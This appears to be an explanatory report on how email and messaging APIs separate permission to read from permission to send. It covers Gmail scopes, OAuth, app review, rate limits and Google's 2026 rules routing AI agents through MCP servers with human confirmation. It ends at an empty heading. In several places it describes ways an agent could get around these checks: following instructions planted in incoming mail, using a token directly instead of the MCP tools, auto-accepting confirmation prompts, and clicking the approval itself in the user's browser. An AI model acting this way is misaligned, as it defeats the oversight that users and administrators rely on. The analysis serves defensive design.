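# Separate permissions to read and to send in email, messaging and social media APIs, and whether they constrain AI agents

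## How permission to read is separated from permission to send

Email services, messaging apps and social networks let outside software act on a user's account through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a program can make, such as to fetch a message or send one. Calendar apps, customer-support tools and newsletter schedulers have used these interfaces for years. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action, now use them to sort mail, answer colleagues and post on people's behalf. Many of these services let a user grant a program some permissions and withhold others, so an app may be allowed to read a mailbox but not send from it, or the reverse.

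The separation matters because an app that reads too much gets information it should not have, while an app that sends a message it shouldn't contacts other people in the user's name, often with no way to take the message back. How far the separation restrains an AI agent depends on who enforces it and whether the agent has another way into the account.

### From a shared password to separate permissions

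From early on, email programs sent messages to a server over one protocol, SMTP, and fetched them over another, POP3 or IMAP. This separation gave users little control over third-party apps, because the same username and password commonly worked for both. An app that asked for the password to display someone's inbox could usually use it to send messages too.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with giving apps a user's password. Apps had to store the password, typically in clear text. Users could not limit an app to part of their account or to a period of time, and they could revoke one app's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A breach of any one app exposed the password and all the data it protected. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that the service issues to one app, with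 the user's approval, for a specified set of actions. Each named permission in that set is called a scope.

The 2012 standard still let an app take the user's password and exchange it for a token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) forbids this, partly because it trains people to type their passwords outside the service's own login page.

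Older mail protocols such as IMAP and POP3 may not support separate permissions to read and to send. A developer posting as Tsutsumi on Google's cloud forum reported that Google had told the team to replace a full-mailbox scope with one scope for reading and another for sending. The app could then no longer log in to fetch mail, and restoring the full scope fixed the problem. Tsutsumi concluded from an answer on another forum that the read-only scope works through Google's web API but not over IMAP or POP3. One forum thread is weak evidence, but if Tsutsumi is right, an agent that connects to Gmail over IMAP has permission for the whole mailbox, even if its task requires much less.

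### One grant, step by step

An OAuth grant involves the user, the app, an authorization server that issues tokens, and a resource server that holds the messages. The same company often runs both servers. For example, the developer of an app that summarises a person's mail first registers it with the platform, which gives the app an identifier called the client ID.

1. The app sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with its client ID and a list of the scopes it wants.
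2. The authorization server logs the user in, so that the app never sees the password, and shows a consent screen that describes the request. Google, for instance, describes Gmail's sending scope as "Send email on your behalf."
3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the app with a short-lived code. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most and allows the app to use the code only once.
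4. The app exchanges the code for an access token and, in many cases, a refresh token, with which it can later obtain new access tokens.
5. The app attaches the access token to every request it makes, and the resource server checks the token before it answers.

The authorization server may grant less than the app requests in the first step, but it must tell the app if it does. Some consent screens let the user choose which permissions to grant. Google (2025) announced one for small web apps and add-ons written in its Apps Script language. In Google's example, a user can give a script access to their spreadsheets but not their forms. On other screens, the user must grant everything the app requests or refuse the app.

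Under Hardt's specification, an app can use a refresh token to get new access tokens only with the same scope or a narrower one. An app that was first given permission only to read must therefore ask the user for permission to send before it can do so.

The OAuth standard does not define what any scope means. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, note that there is no central registry of scopes and that each authorization server defines its own. OAuth lets platforms enforce separate permissions to read and to send, but each platform decides whether and how to separate them.

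### A read-only token that tries to send

Suppose the summarising app holds a token with a single Gmail scope, `gmail.readonly`, and requests a message by its ID. Google's *Method: users.messages.get* lists four scopes, any one of which is enough for this request. `gmail.readonly` is among them, so Gmail returns the message. The app then tries to send a reply. Google's *Method: users.messages.send* also lists four acceptable scopes, but `gmail.readonly` is not one of them, so Gmail rejects the request.

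Jones and Hardt define a standard error for this refusal, `insufficient_scope`. The resource server should return it with the web status code 403 ("Forbidden") and may name the scope that the app lacks. A developer's forum post, *Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes."*, quotes Gmail's wording. Gmail rejected the request even though the developer's file listed the full-mailbox scope, and the replies don't establish why.

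The platform's server, rather than the app's code or any model inside the app, refuses requests to send. Lodderstedt and colleagues require every resource server to verify, for every request, that the token covers that particular action on that particular resource, and to refuse the request if it does not. With conventional software, this guards against bugs and dishonest developers. With an AI agent, it also guards against the model's own choices. A developer can instruct a model never to send mail, but the model may misapply the instruction or follow a contrary one that a stranger has planted in an incoming message (prompt injection). The server's check does not depend on why the model made the request. If an attacker persuades a model that has only a read-only token to send mail, the server rejects the request with a 403 error.

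A read-only scope limits only the token it is attached to. The usual kind is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt define as one that any party who has it can use. If the same computer also stores a file containing a sending token for the user's newsletter tool, and the agent can open that file, the agent can send messages. An agent with a read-only token also still reads whatever strangers send to the mailbox, and it could pass on what it reads through any other channel it has, such as a request to a website.

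### Delegated and application permissions, review and rate limits

The summarising app acts for one person. Microsoft calls this a delegated permission: the app may do only what its own permissions and the user's rights both allow. In Microsoft's example, an app with delegated permission to read all files can read only those that its user, Tom, could already open. An application permission works with no user signed in. Permission to read all files, granted this way, covers every file in the organisation, and only certain administrators can consent to it. Hardt's standard supports this with a grant in which the app presents its own credentials and no user takes part. The type of permission affects how far an agent's mistake can spread, but even a delegated permission doesn't ensure that anyone is watching, because an app with a refresh token can keep working after the user has left the screen.

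In app review, a platform checks an app before the app may ask the public for certain permissions. Google sorts Gmail's scopes into three classes by sensitivity and sets stricter requirements for the more sensitive ones, including a security assessment for apps that store or transmit the most sensitive data on servers. Reviewers ask for a reason for each scope. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* gives the example of an app that needs a user's calendar to show it on a scheduling screen. That format suits software with a fixed function, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can describe its purpose only broadly, because the assistant does whatever its user asks. The platform probably learns more from review about who built such an agent and how they handle data than about what the agent will send. Review also happens before the agent is used, so there are no messages to examine.

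Rate limits cap how many requests or messages an app or account may make in a given time. Google says it has usage tiers because of API abuse and large, unintended outflows of data, and it expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier. Unlike a limit on API requests, Gmail's daily sending limit counts all of a user's mail, whether it goes out through the API, the website or an ordinary mail program, as Google's *Resolve errors* explains. An agent therefore cannot escape this limit by moving from the API to the browser. However, Gmail can take several minutes to start refusing mail after a user exceeds the limit, and Google's advice to developers who reach a per-user limit includes splitting the work across several accounts. A rate limit can stop a runaway agent from mailing thousands of people, but not from sending a single message to the wrong person.

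### The session cookie

A person who opens a mailbox in a browser does not use the OAuth system that governs an app's access to it. After login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser returns with each later request so that the site can recognise the user. Like a bearer token, the cookie generally works for whoever holds it. But while an access token ties a named app to a list of scopes, a session cookie represents the user and normally allows everything the user can do on the site, including reading and sending. A site may ask for the password again before an unusually sensitive step, such as changing that password, but rarely before sending a message.

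An agent that clicks and types in a logged-in browser needs no consent screen and presents no client ID, and the platform receives its requests as the user's own. Like the apps that collected passwords before OAuth, the agent has access to the whole account. The platform cannot enforce separate permissions for reading and sending, and the user cannot revoke the agent's access on the platform's side without ending the session.

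### What a scope leaves out

Even when an agent uses the API, a scope controls what kind of action the app may take but usually little else about that action.

Most obviously, permission to send doesn't limit who receives the message. According to Google, Gmail's sending function delivers to the addresses in the message's To, Cc and Bcc headers. The app writes those headers, so an agent with a token to answer a colleague can also use it to write to a stranger. The token doesn't restrict what the message says either. It also doesn't limit how many messages the agent sends, which is why platforms need separate rate limits.

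A scope also cannot show whether the user intended a particular message, because the user agreed once, perhaps months earlier, to sending in general. This was tolerable with conventional software because a person had usually pressed a button just before the request went out. Google's November 2026 announcement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, described the company's older APIs as built "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent." An agent can make the request without anyone pressing a button. Google's new rules for agents add a step where the user confirms an email before it is sent, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026).

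These omissions come more from convention than from limits in OAuth. Each service defines its own scopes, so a service could define one that allows sending only to listed addresses. Lodderstedt and colleagues also mention a parameter, `authorization_details`, that can specify the resources and actions a token covers. A few existing permissions carry conditions. Google has a scope for Gmail add-ons that allows sending only when the user interacts with the add-on. Microsoft's permission names have a place for a constraint, with values such as "Shared" or "Selected", but the listed values limit which data an app can reach, not whom it can write to. With a list of permitted recipients, users would also have to know in advance whom the agent might need to contact.

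Platforms fill these gaps to different degrees, and five questions bring out the differences between them.

1. **Can an app read without sending?** A search tool or a summariser needs nothing more. If the answer is yes, an agent that goes astray cannot use its token to write to anyone.
2. **Can an app draft without sending?** This would let an agent prepare replies while a person presses the send button. Where one permission covers both acts, that last human check depends on the app's design, and the platform does not enforce it.
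3. **Can an app send without reading?** An alert service needs only this. With no access to the mailbox, an agent cannot leak its contents, and strangers cannot use incoming mail to slip it instructions.
4. **Can a user or administrator limit an app to certain recipients?** The limit might sit in the permission itself, in the places where the app is a member, or in a rule that the recipient must have agreed to hear from the sender.
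5. **Can anyone tell the app from a human?** The platform can usually do so when the app uses a client ID of its own. The recipient can do so only if the message carries some visible mark. Telling an AI agent from other software is harder still. Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions for identities registered as agents, a rule that catches an agent only if someone has registered it as one.

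## Gmail: which permissions read, draft and send, and how Google reviews them

Gmail can let an app read messages without sending them, or send without reading, but any permission to write drafts also lets the app send. Google classes its permissions, which it calls scopes, as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. Non-sensitive scopes give the least access and require only a basic check. Sensitive scopes give access to specific user data and require further verification. Restricted scopes give wide access to user data, and Google reviews them most strictly.

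| Scope | What an app can do with it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Read all messages and settings, and change nothing | Restricted |
| `gmail.metadata` | Read labels and headers, but not the text or attachments | Restricted |
| `gmail.send` | Send messages, and neither read nor change the mailbox | Sensitive |
| `gmail.compose` | Create, read, edit and delete drafts; send drafts and new messages | Restricted |
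| `gmail.modify` | Read, draft, send, label and move to trash; everything except immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| `gmail.insert` | Add messages to the user's own mailbox | Restricted |
| Full-mailbox scope | Everything, including permanent deletion | Restricted |
| `gmail.labels` | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change settings and filters | Restricted |
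| `gmail.addons.current.message.readonly` | Read messages while the add-on is running | Sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.message.metadata` | Read message metadata while the add-on is running | Sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.message.action` | Read messages when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |
| `gmail.addons.current.action.compose` | Manage drafts and send mail when the user interacts with the add-on | Non-sensitive |

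Another restricted scope, `gmail.settings.sharing`, covers aliases and forwarding rules, and only an organisation's administrators can grant it.

The last four scopes in the table are for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. Google gives a lot of weight to whether the user is present. An ordinary app needs a restricted scope to manage drafts and send mail, but an add-on that does this only when the user interacts with it needs a non-sensitive one. An agent that answers mail overnight can't use the add-on scope, because no user is there to interact with it.

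According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, the full-mailbox scope covers any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3. This supports Tsutsumi's conclusion about the older mail protocols. If an app uses SMTP only to send mail, Google says that the full-mailbox scope breaks its minimum-scope policy and that the developer must move to the Gmail API and `gmail.send`.

An app may also be able to send email without any Gmail scope. The Drive scope `drive.scripts` lets an app edit the user's Apps Script programs, and Google warns in its description of the scope that an app could change a script with access to Gmail so that it sends email. An app could also send email through calendar invitations.

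### Why reading gets the heavier review

An app that requests only `gmail.send` does not need a third-party security assessment, and Google mentions this when it encourages developers to choose that scope. An app that requests only `gmail.metadata` is in the restricted class, even though it cannot read the body of a message or send email.

The classes reflect how much of the user's data an app can get, rather than what the app can do to other people. Google's developer policy has a similar emphasis. Under it, Google tightly restricts when apps can transfer user data or let people read it, and approves only uses that benefit the user, such as productivity features and backup.

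Read access deserves close protection because a mailbox can hold years of private correspondence, along with password-reset links for the user's other accounts. An app that can only send can't see any of this. But it can send a single email in the user's name that promises a customer a refund or asks a colleague to pay a false invoice, and the recipient never agreed to anything on a consent screen.

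Most AI assistants have to read mail to be useful, so they already face Google's review for restricted scopes. An app that requests `gmail.readonly` can add `gmail.send` without facing a stricter class of review, although the developer has to justify one more scope. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason to leave reading out of an app that only sends than to leave sending out of an app that only reads.

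### No permission to draft without sending

Suppose an assistant is meant to read incoming mail and leave replies in the drafts folder for the user to check. It can read mail with `gmail.readonly`, but creating a draft requires `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` or the full-mailbox scope, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. Each of these, even `gmail.compose`, the narrowest, also authorizes the assistant to send messages to anyone.

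Developers can easily miss that `gmail.compose` also allows sending. Verdent, a software vendor, recommends the scope "for draft creation without sending" in a setup guide, a few lines after describing it as one that creates and sends drafts. Google's advice to developers is also confusing. It recommends `gmail.send` for apps that send mail and don't manage drafts, then recommends `gmail.compose` for the same purpose in the next line.

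Google's own Gmail connection for AI agents has also used scopes that allow more than its tools do. It is an MCP server, which offers a service's functions to agents as a fixed list of tools under a standard called the Model Context Protocol. DragApp's *Gmail MCP Server* describes the preview version of July 2026 as having ten tools, including one that created drafts but none that sent mail. The server used two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. An agent that could use only those tools couldn't send mail, but the scopes on its token also allowed Gmail's ordinary sending method.

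By the end of November, Google had added tools to send, reply and forward. The `gmail.compose` permission covers sending, so a user who had granted it in the summer to an assistant that only wrote drafts had already given that assistant permission to send. The confirmation step that Help Net Security reported is a separate check and does not limit what the permission allows.

A developer who wants an assistant only to read and draft has two options. The first is to request `gmail.readonly` alone and show the suggested reply in the assistant's own window for the user to copy into Gmail. Gmail's server will then refuse any attempt to send. The second is to request `gmail.compose` as well and keep the token in a separate program that creates drafts at the model's request but rejects its requests to send. This is more convenient, and it can work well if the model can't access the token. But only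 the developer's code then enforces the limit, and the user has to trust that it works, because the consent screen describes an app that can send.

### Verification and the security assessment

Before an app asks the public for restricted scopes, its developer has to show Google what the app does. Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes the process, which can take several weeks.

1. Google checks the app's branding, including its name, home page and privacy policy. This typically takes two or three business days.
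2. The developer chooses from a list of permitted application types, describes how the app will use the restricted scopes and explains why narrower ones would not be enough.
3. The developer records a video of the consent screen and of the features that depend on each scope. If the app is a platform for automating tasks, the video must also show how users create workflows and in which directions their data flows.
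4. If the app can access restricted data from or through a third-party server, an assessor that Google has approved examines its security. The developer must repeat this assessment at least every 12 months.

Google's wording appears to apply the fourth step even to an agent that runs on the user's own computer, if the agent sends the text of emails to a language model that another company hosts. The data then passes through a third-party server.

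The assessment is called the Cloud Application Security Assessment, or CASA. Leviathan Security's *Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA)* describes two levels. At the first, a laboratory verifies evidence that the developer provides, and at the second, the laboratory does the testing. Google says the required level may rise as an app's user base or handling of data changes, and that an app that has passed at the second level stays at that level in later years.

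Laboratories charge very different prices for the assessment. TAC Security's *Google CASA Partner* listed the first level at $675 in August 2026, and TAC Security's *ESOF AppSec ADA CASA* listed the second level at $5,400 a year in March. Leviathan Security charges $3,000 to $6,000 for the first level, depending on how soon the work starts. A company can usually afford these prices, but they could stop a volunteer from offering a free mail assistant to the public.

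The assessment mostly concerns conventional software security. Kihlberg Wallström, whose workflow product OAIZ needs to read and label Gmail messages, writes that the laboratory tests an app against a general application security standard and verifies its architecture. These checks could reveal that an app stores its tokens carelessly, but they are less likely to reveal whether a language model will follow an instruction hidden in an email, since that also depends on the model and the message.

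For a general-purpose tool, the video is as hard to provide as the written reason for each scope. One user of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, wrote in the n8n forum thread *Did you validate your Google Cloud Console app?* that it was impossible to show every use of their app. They already had several automations and expected to build dozens more.

### How n8n and other connectors widen a grant

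People often connect an agent to Gmail through an intermediary such as n8n, which may choose the scopes. In another thread on the same forum, *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user going through Google's verification wanted an app that could send email and work with a calendar. The user needed only one Gmail scope, `gmail.send`, but Google detected others, including `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.modify`, `gmail.compose` and full access.

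The user had not listed these scopes in Google's console and believed that n8n's standard Gmail credentials were requesting them. They asked how to make n8n request only `gmail.send`. The thread closed with one reply, from someone asking whether they had found a solution. Nobody from n8n confirmed the user's diagnosis.

If the explanation is right, the extra scopes would have given a workflow meant only to send messages a token that could also read the whole mailbox and permanently delete its contents. They would also have moved the app from the sensitive class to the restricted one, which has a stricter review and may require a yearly assessment. According to the user, Google would not approve the app unless it requested only the scopes it needed.

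Other intermediaries also ask for several permissions at once. Cequence's *Google Workspace Gmail MCP server* lists five scopes: `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose`, `gmail.send`, `gmail.modify` and the full-mailbox scope, which already covers everything the other four allow. Workato's *Gmail MCP server* lists permissions to view messages, edit labels and send mail, and a broader permission to read, compose and send. This is probably because one connector serves many customers with different workflows, and it is simpler to request everything any of them might need.

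Google lets developers request scopes only for features they have already built. This rule does little to limit the scopes a connector requests, because the connector may well have a feature for each one, even if a particular customer uses only one of those features.

Google has also added scopes to the instructions for its own MCP server. In August 2026, it told developers to add `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`. By the end of November, the instructions also included `gmail.modify`, which by itself allows reading, drafting and sending, and `gmail.settings.basic` for agents that create filters. Developers who set up the server manually can still select fewer scopes.

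### Apps that need no verification

Google makes several exceptions to the review. Google does not require verification for personal apps with fewer than 100 users, for apps still in testing or for apps that only people in one organisation use. The main conditions are these:

- **Testing.** The developer can name up to 100 test users. Google's *Manage App Audience* says that each user's consent expires after seven days, and so does any refresh token that came with it.
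- **Published without verification.** Users see a warning before they can grant sensitive or restricted scopes. Google allows 100 new users over the whole lifetime of the project, and the developer cannot reset the count.
- **Internal.** Everyone in the organisation can use the app, with no warning and no cap of 100. Google notes that the consent screen may not list the scopes, so employees may not see what they are granting.

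An administrator can also mark an outside app as trusted, which removes the limit of 100 test users and the seven-day expiry for that organisation. Google's pages conflict on whether apps that administrators install need verification. Its list of exceptions includes apps that an administrator has trusted or installed, but *Restricted scope verification* requires verification when an app that administrators install across an organisation uses sensitive or restricted scopes.

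Self-hosted agents, which people run on their own computers or rented servers, often connect through the personal and testing exceptions. The user registers a project with Google and formally becomes the developer of an app with one user. Make's *Connecting to Google services using custom OAuth client* explains how to do this with an ordinary Gmail account, and n8n explains how to add test users. In *Setting Up OpenClaw, Part 6*, the blogger quincylabs describes doing the same for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act without supervision.

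Google has made this route easier. In early 2026 it published a command-line tool for Gmail and its other Workspace apps, with instructions for OpenClaw (TechRadar, *Google has quietly made Workspace apps work better with OpenClaw*). Google did not officially support the tool at the time. By the end of November, Google's console also had a "personal mode", which creates agent credentials that work only with the user's own account and need no verification. Google's new rules will require agents to connect through its MCP servers or command-line tool from February 2027, but agents in personal mode will still not go through app review.

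It makes sense to let people run their own software on their own mail, and one person's setup mistake exposes only their own mailbox. But the cap of 100 users applies to each project, not to each piece of software. If 50,000 people install the same open-source agent and each registers a project, Google sees 50,000 apps with one user each, and no reviewer looks at their shared code, even though a flaw in it could affect all 50,000 mailboxes.

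Users can also easily avoid the seven-day expiry, which makes them renew their consent every week. Renewing is a nuisance, but it regularly reminds them that the agent still has access. In the forum thread about the verification video, one reply recommends publishing the app without verifying it so that the token doesn't expire. The user then has to click past Google's warning about an unverified app, but they learn little from the warning because the app is their own.

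### How many people one agent could reach in a day

Google measures API use in quota units. Sending a message uses 100 units, reading one uses 20 and creating a draft uses 10. Google allows an app 6,000 units a minute for each user and 1.2 million a minute for the whole project. Google began introducing these quotas on 1 May 2026, according to its *Gmail API release notes*, and let projects that already used the API keep their old quotas for at least 60 days.

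An agent can therefore send 60 messages a minute from one account, or read 300. Reading at that rate for a day would cover about 430,000 messages, more than most mailboxes contain. Google plans to start charging in April 2027 for projects that use more than 80 million units in a day. One user's agent, limited to 6,000 units a minute, can use at most 8.64 million a day, about 11% of that threshold.

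Separate daily limits apply to sending. A paid Workspace account can send 2,000 messages in any 24 hours, to at most 3,000 different people, of whom no more than 2,000 can be outside the organisation. For free consumer accounts, Warmforge's *What Are the Gmail Sending Limits in 2026?* gives a limit of 500 messages a day, and InboxAlly's *Understanding Gmail’s Recipient and Sending Limits* gives 500 outside recipients. Both companies sell services to people who send bulk email. Their figures are consistent with a Google help page that describes an error for emails to more than 500 recipients.

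A message sent through the API can have up to 500 recipients, so an agent does not need many messages to reach these limits.

| Account | Most people in a day | Fewest messages needed | Time to send the day's maximum of separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free consumer | About 500 | 1 | About 8 minutes (500 messages) |
| Paid Workspace | 3,000, with at most 2,000 outside the organisation | 6 | About 33 minutes (2,000 messages) |

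These are upper bounds. A confused agent would usually have to find the addresses first, though one that can read the mailbox can take them from old messages. In a small company, an agent could reach only the 2,000 outsiders and the company's own staff. The totals could also go slightly over the limits because Gmail doesn't start refusing mail immediately. Automatically forwarded messages have a separate limit of 10,000 a day.

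An attacker who takes over a service that holds tokens for many users can reach far more people. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 customers with paid Workspace accounts and permission to send from each. Six messages from every account, each with 500 recipients, would reach up to 3 million people, or fewer if the customers' contacts overlap. The 6,000 messages would use 600,000 quota units, half of the project's limit for one minute. Gmail's spam filters might catch many of the messages, but the API quota would not stop them. Google's security assessment is clearly useful here because it examines how well the service protects its customers' data.

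An account that reaches the daily sending limit can't send new mail for up to 24 hours, whether the user or an agent writes it. A user whose agent has just emailed 2,000 customers by mistake may have to wait until the next day to send a correction from the same address.

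## Google's 2026 rules for AI agents in Gmail and Workspace

On 24 November 2026, Google announced that AI agents will have to reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other Workspace apps through connections that Google runs. It plans to start enforcing the rule on 1 February 2027. Conventional software can keep using the older REST APIs, including the Gmail API.

Google's reason is that a valid token no longer shows what the user wants, since an agent can send without anyone pressing a button. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) reports that Google designed its existing APIs for software that behaves predictably. Help Net Security quotes Google executives Chandu Thota and Brad Calder: "Policy checks, data boundaries, and human confirmation have to live in the request path." They want the checks to sit between the agent and the mailbox, so that safety does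 not depend on the model or its developer.

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes two approved ways for agents to connect. Agents that run in the cloud or on the web can use Google's MCP servers, and those on a developer's machine can use the Workspace CLI, a tool that takes typed commands.

### What an MCP server does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, originally from Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to outside services. An MCP server sits between an agent and a service such as Gmail. It gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and its required inputs, and turns the agent's calls into requests to that service. The MCP client is the program that runs the model and connects to the server, such as Claude's desktop app.

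An agent using the ordinary Gmail API can make any request that its scopes allow, but through an MCP server it can use only the tools the server provides. In June 2026, when the Gmail server was still in preview, Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten tools: two for finding and reading conversations, two for creating and listing drafts, and six for labels. In an example from Google's setup guide, a user asks what Ariel said in her last email about the marketing plan, and the client calls `search_threads` to find the conversation and then `get_thread` to fetch the text.

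Anyone can write an MCP server for Gmail, and several companies have. The protocol itself doesn't make an agent safer, because a server can offer a sending tool with no checks. Google's servers differ because Google hosts them and can refuse or delay a call before it reaches the mailbox.

The agent can't change the list of tools, but Google can change it at any time. Google presents this as an advantage, since agents that look up the tools when they run will get improvements automatically.

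### Whether the Gmail server can send email

Reports of the announcement seem to conflict. Help Net Security lists sending email among the actions that need the user's confirmation, which implies that agents can send. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) states that the Gmail server can't send at all.

The server has tools to send, reply, forward and edit drafts, but most developers can't use them. They "require partner access and aren't generally available", according to the Google quota page that Smith quotes. In the example in Google's setup guide, the agent leaves an email in the drafts folder, and the user reviews it and sends it from Gmail.

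Google has not announced who qualifies as a partner, according to Smith. Anthropic advertises that its Workspace connector for Claude can send, reply to and forward email, which suggests that Anthropic has access. The same user may grant a small developer's agent the same scopes, and that agent may still only be able to create drafts.

Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending, but the public server gives these smaller developers something close to this. The agent can write a reply, but a person has to open Gmail and send it. This limit exists only because the server's tool list has no tool for sending. An agent that gets its own token, for example by running commands on the computer where the client stores it, can still send through the older Gmail API.

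According to Smith, the public tools also include a Chat server that can send messages and a Calendar server that can create events. Calendar events can include emailed invitations to guests, so an agent that can't send mail may still be able to send text to someone outside the company. The press reports don't include Chat messages or invitations in their examples of confirmed actions.

### Agent identities and administrators' controls

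Google asks developers to give each agent its own OAuth client ID and to select a setting labelled "Use this client for an AI-powered agent". Its MCP servers reject requests made for a signed-in user if the client lacks this setting. If a product has both conventional and AI features, its developer can create a second client for the agent. An administrator can then see the agent separately and block it without disabling the rest of the product.

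Google makes an exception for service accounts with domain-wide delegation, which are non-human accounts that an administrator has authorised to act as any user in the organisation. Developers can't apply the agent setting to them, so the accounts that can reach the most mailboxes don't carry the label that identifies agents. Google says its servers still accept requests from these accounts and rely on the administrator's delegation settings.

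Administrators get several other controls:

- **Access.** They can allow or remove individual agents in the admin console.
- **Confirmation.** They can set policies for the actions that a user must approve. Mynavi News gives three examples: sending mail outside the organisation, changing who can open a Drive file, and editing data in bulk.
- **Data-loss rules.** Many organisations already have rules that stop staff from sending out certain information, such as customers' card numbers. Google now applies these rules to agents automatically.
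- **Audit logs.** The logs record what an agent did and whether the user approved it.

Google began releasing these features on 24 November and expected the rollout to take about two weeks. It plans to let users see an agent's activity and revoke its access themselves, and to let administrators and users block outside agents from particular emails, files and folders. It also plans to add approvals that expire after a set time.

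These controls help with different kinds of mistake. A data-loss rule can detect a card number, but it is unlikely to detect that an agent has promised a customer the wrong delivery date. An audit log would help someone find out afterwards how the agent came to make that promise. Only the confirmation step lets a person read the message before it is sent.

The Workspace AI Tools Addendum, which accompanied the announcement and supplements Google's API terms, also restricts what developers do with data after an agent has read it. Smith reports that they may process it only for tasks the user has authorised, must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on storing material derived from Workspace data, such as an assistant's searchable index of old emails. A scope can't impose any of these limits because it has no effect once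 the data has left Google's servers, so Google will have to rely on contracts and audits.

### One attempted send, from request to answer

Suppose a partner's assistant has permission to send, and its user asks it to email a revised quote to a customer. Google's setup guide and the documentation for MCP suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The model chooses the sending tool and fills in the address, subject and text.
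2. The MCP client passes the call to Google's server, along with the user's access token.
3. The server checks that the client has the agent setting and that the token's scopes cover sending. Google also checks the request against the organisation's permissions and data-loss rules. If a check fails, the attempt ends here.
4. The customer is outside the organisation, so the server treats the action as sensitive. It holds the message and asks the client to get the user's answer. This kind of request is called elicitation, and mcp-use's *Elicitation*, the guide to a software library for MCP, explains that it happens in the middle of the tool call.
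5. The client shows the user a form.
6. The user accepts or declines, and the client returns the answer. If the user accepts, the server sends the email. Otherwise the email does not go out.

This is better than telling a model to ask before it sends, because the server shows the form regardless of the model's output. The user still has to read the form carefully, and someone who approves thirty routine emails a day will probably stop checking the addresses. The form also helps much less if it doesn't show the full message.

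The fifth step is the weakest, because the client, not Google's server, displays the form and returns the answer. Nuxt, a web framework with its own MCP toolkit, describes elicitation as "client-driven" and warns developers that a client may not support the kind of prompt they want. In mcp-use's sample code, when a server asks the user to visit a web page, the client prints the address and returns "accept" without waiting for the user. A client could handle Google's form the same way, and the server would receive an answer that looked like a person's.

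The confirmation therefore protects a user from a model's mistakes if the client shows the user the prompt and returns the user's answer. It gives much less protection if the client's developer has automated the answer to save time, or if the agent can change the client's settings. Developers are more likely to automate the answer when agents run unattended. For example, a service account can reply to mail overnight, when there may be nobody to respond to the prompts that Google's servers still return for sensitive actions.

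Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) also describes a URL mode, in which the server directs the user to an outside page for sensitive interactions. If Google used this mode for sending, the check could be stronger, because the user could approve the email on a Google page while logged in and the client couldn't supply the answer. Google's setup guide mentions only form prompts. An agent that also controlled the user's logged-in browser could still click the approval button itself.

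Agents may also be able to send mail within an organisation without confirmation. Help Net Security refers to confirmation for sending emails in general, but Mynavi News specifies mail to outsiders and says the prompts follow the administrator's policy. If that policy covers only outside mail, an agent could send a confidential salary list to every employee without confirmation, unless a data-loss prevention rule stopped it.

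### Whether the command-line tool satisfies the addendum

Under the addendum's central clause, a tool "must use a Google MCP" if it is an AI agent or if an agent or AI model drives it. The wording Smith quotes does not mention the command-line tool as an alternative. Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* also mentions only MCP servers.

Google's announcement is more permissive. In it, Google calls the CLI one of two "Google-managed ways to connect AI agents". Dotekománie's *Google zpřístupňuje Workspace pro AI agenty* (2026), summarising the same post, says that agents will have to use either the MCP servers or the CLI from February. It would be odd for Google to punish people for using the CLI with agents after releasing it for that purpose, so this use is probably acceptable in practice. But the clause doesn't name the CLI, so a company that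 needs certainty has a reason to prefer the MCP servers.

In March 2026, Google's CLI built its commands from the company's live catalogue of API functions, according to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*, so new functions appeared in it automatically. Google still advertises "dynamic command discovery" in the November version. If the catalogue includes Gmail's ordinary sending function, the CLI may let independent developers send mail when the MCP server doesn't. Help Net Security reports that the CLI, like the servers, enforces confirmation for sensitive actions.

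### What happens to agents that keep using the older APIs

From 1 February 2027, Google will hold agents that call the REST APIs directly to the limits of its free Standard tier, even if their developers pay for more. Smith and Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, and Playtech all report this. These agents will still work, and Google does not appear to plan an outright block. But their developers will be breaking the terms, and Google may restrict a tool's access or suspend the developer's account.

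This technical limit will barely affect an agent that serves one person. If the Standard limits stay close to the 60 messages a minute that Google allowed each user's app in May, a personal agent will reach Gmail's daily sending limit long before the new rule slows it down. The rule will affect a service with many thousands of users more, because it may need a higher quota for the whole project.

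From February, an agent will be able to reach the same mailbox through either the MCP server or the older API. The MCP server will check the agent's identity and prompt for human confirmation before a sensitive action. The older API will apply a rate limit. Google's executives want human confirmation in the request path, but none of the announced changes adds it to the older API.

The dates, with those in 2027 still only scheduled, are:

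| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | The Gmail MCP server enters developer preview |
| 24 November 2026 | The MCP servers and CLI become generally available; projects need the paid tier, or an exception for internal use, to request more quota |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use Google's approved connections; agents on REST APIs get only Standard quotas |
| 1 April 2027 | Charges begin on the paid tier; projects that have not enrolled return to Standard limits |

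### Quotas and charges for agents

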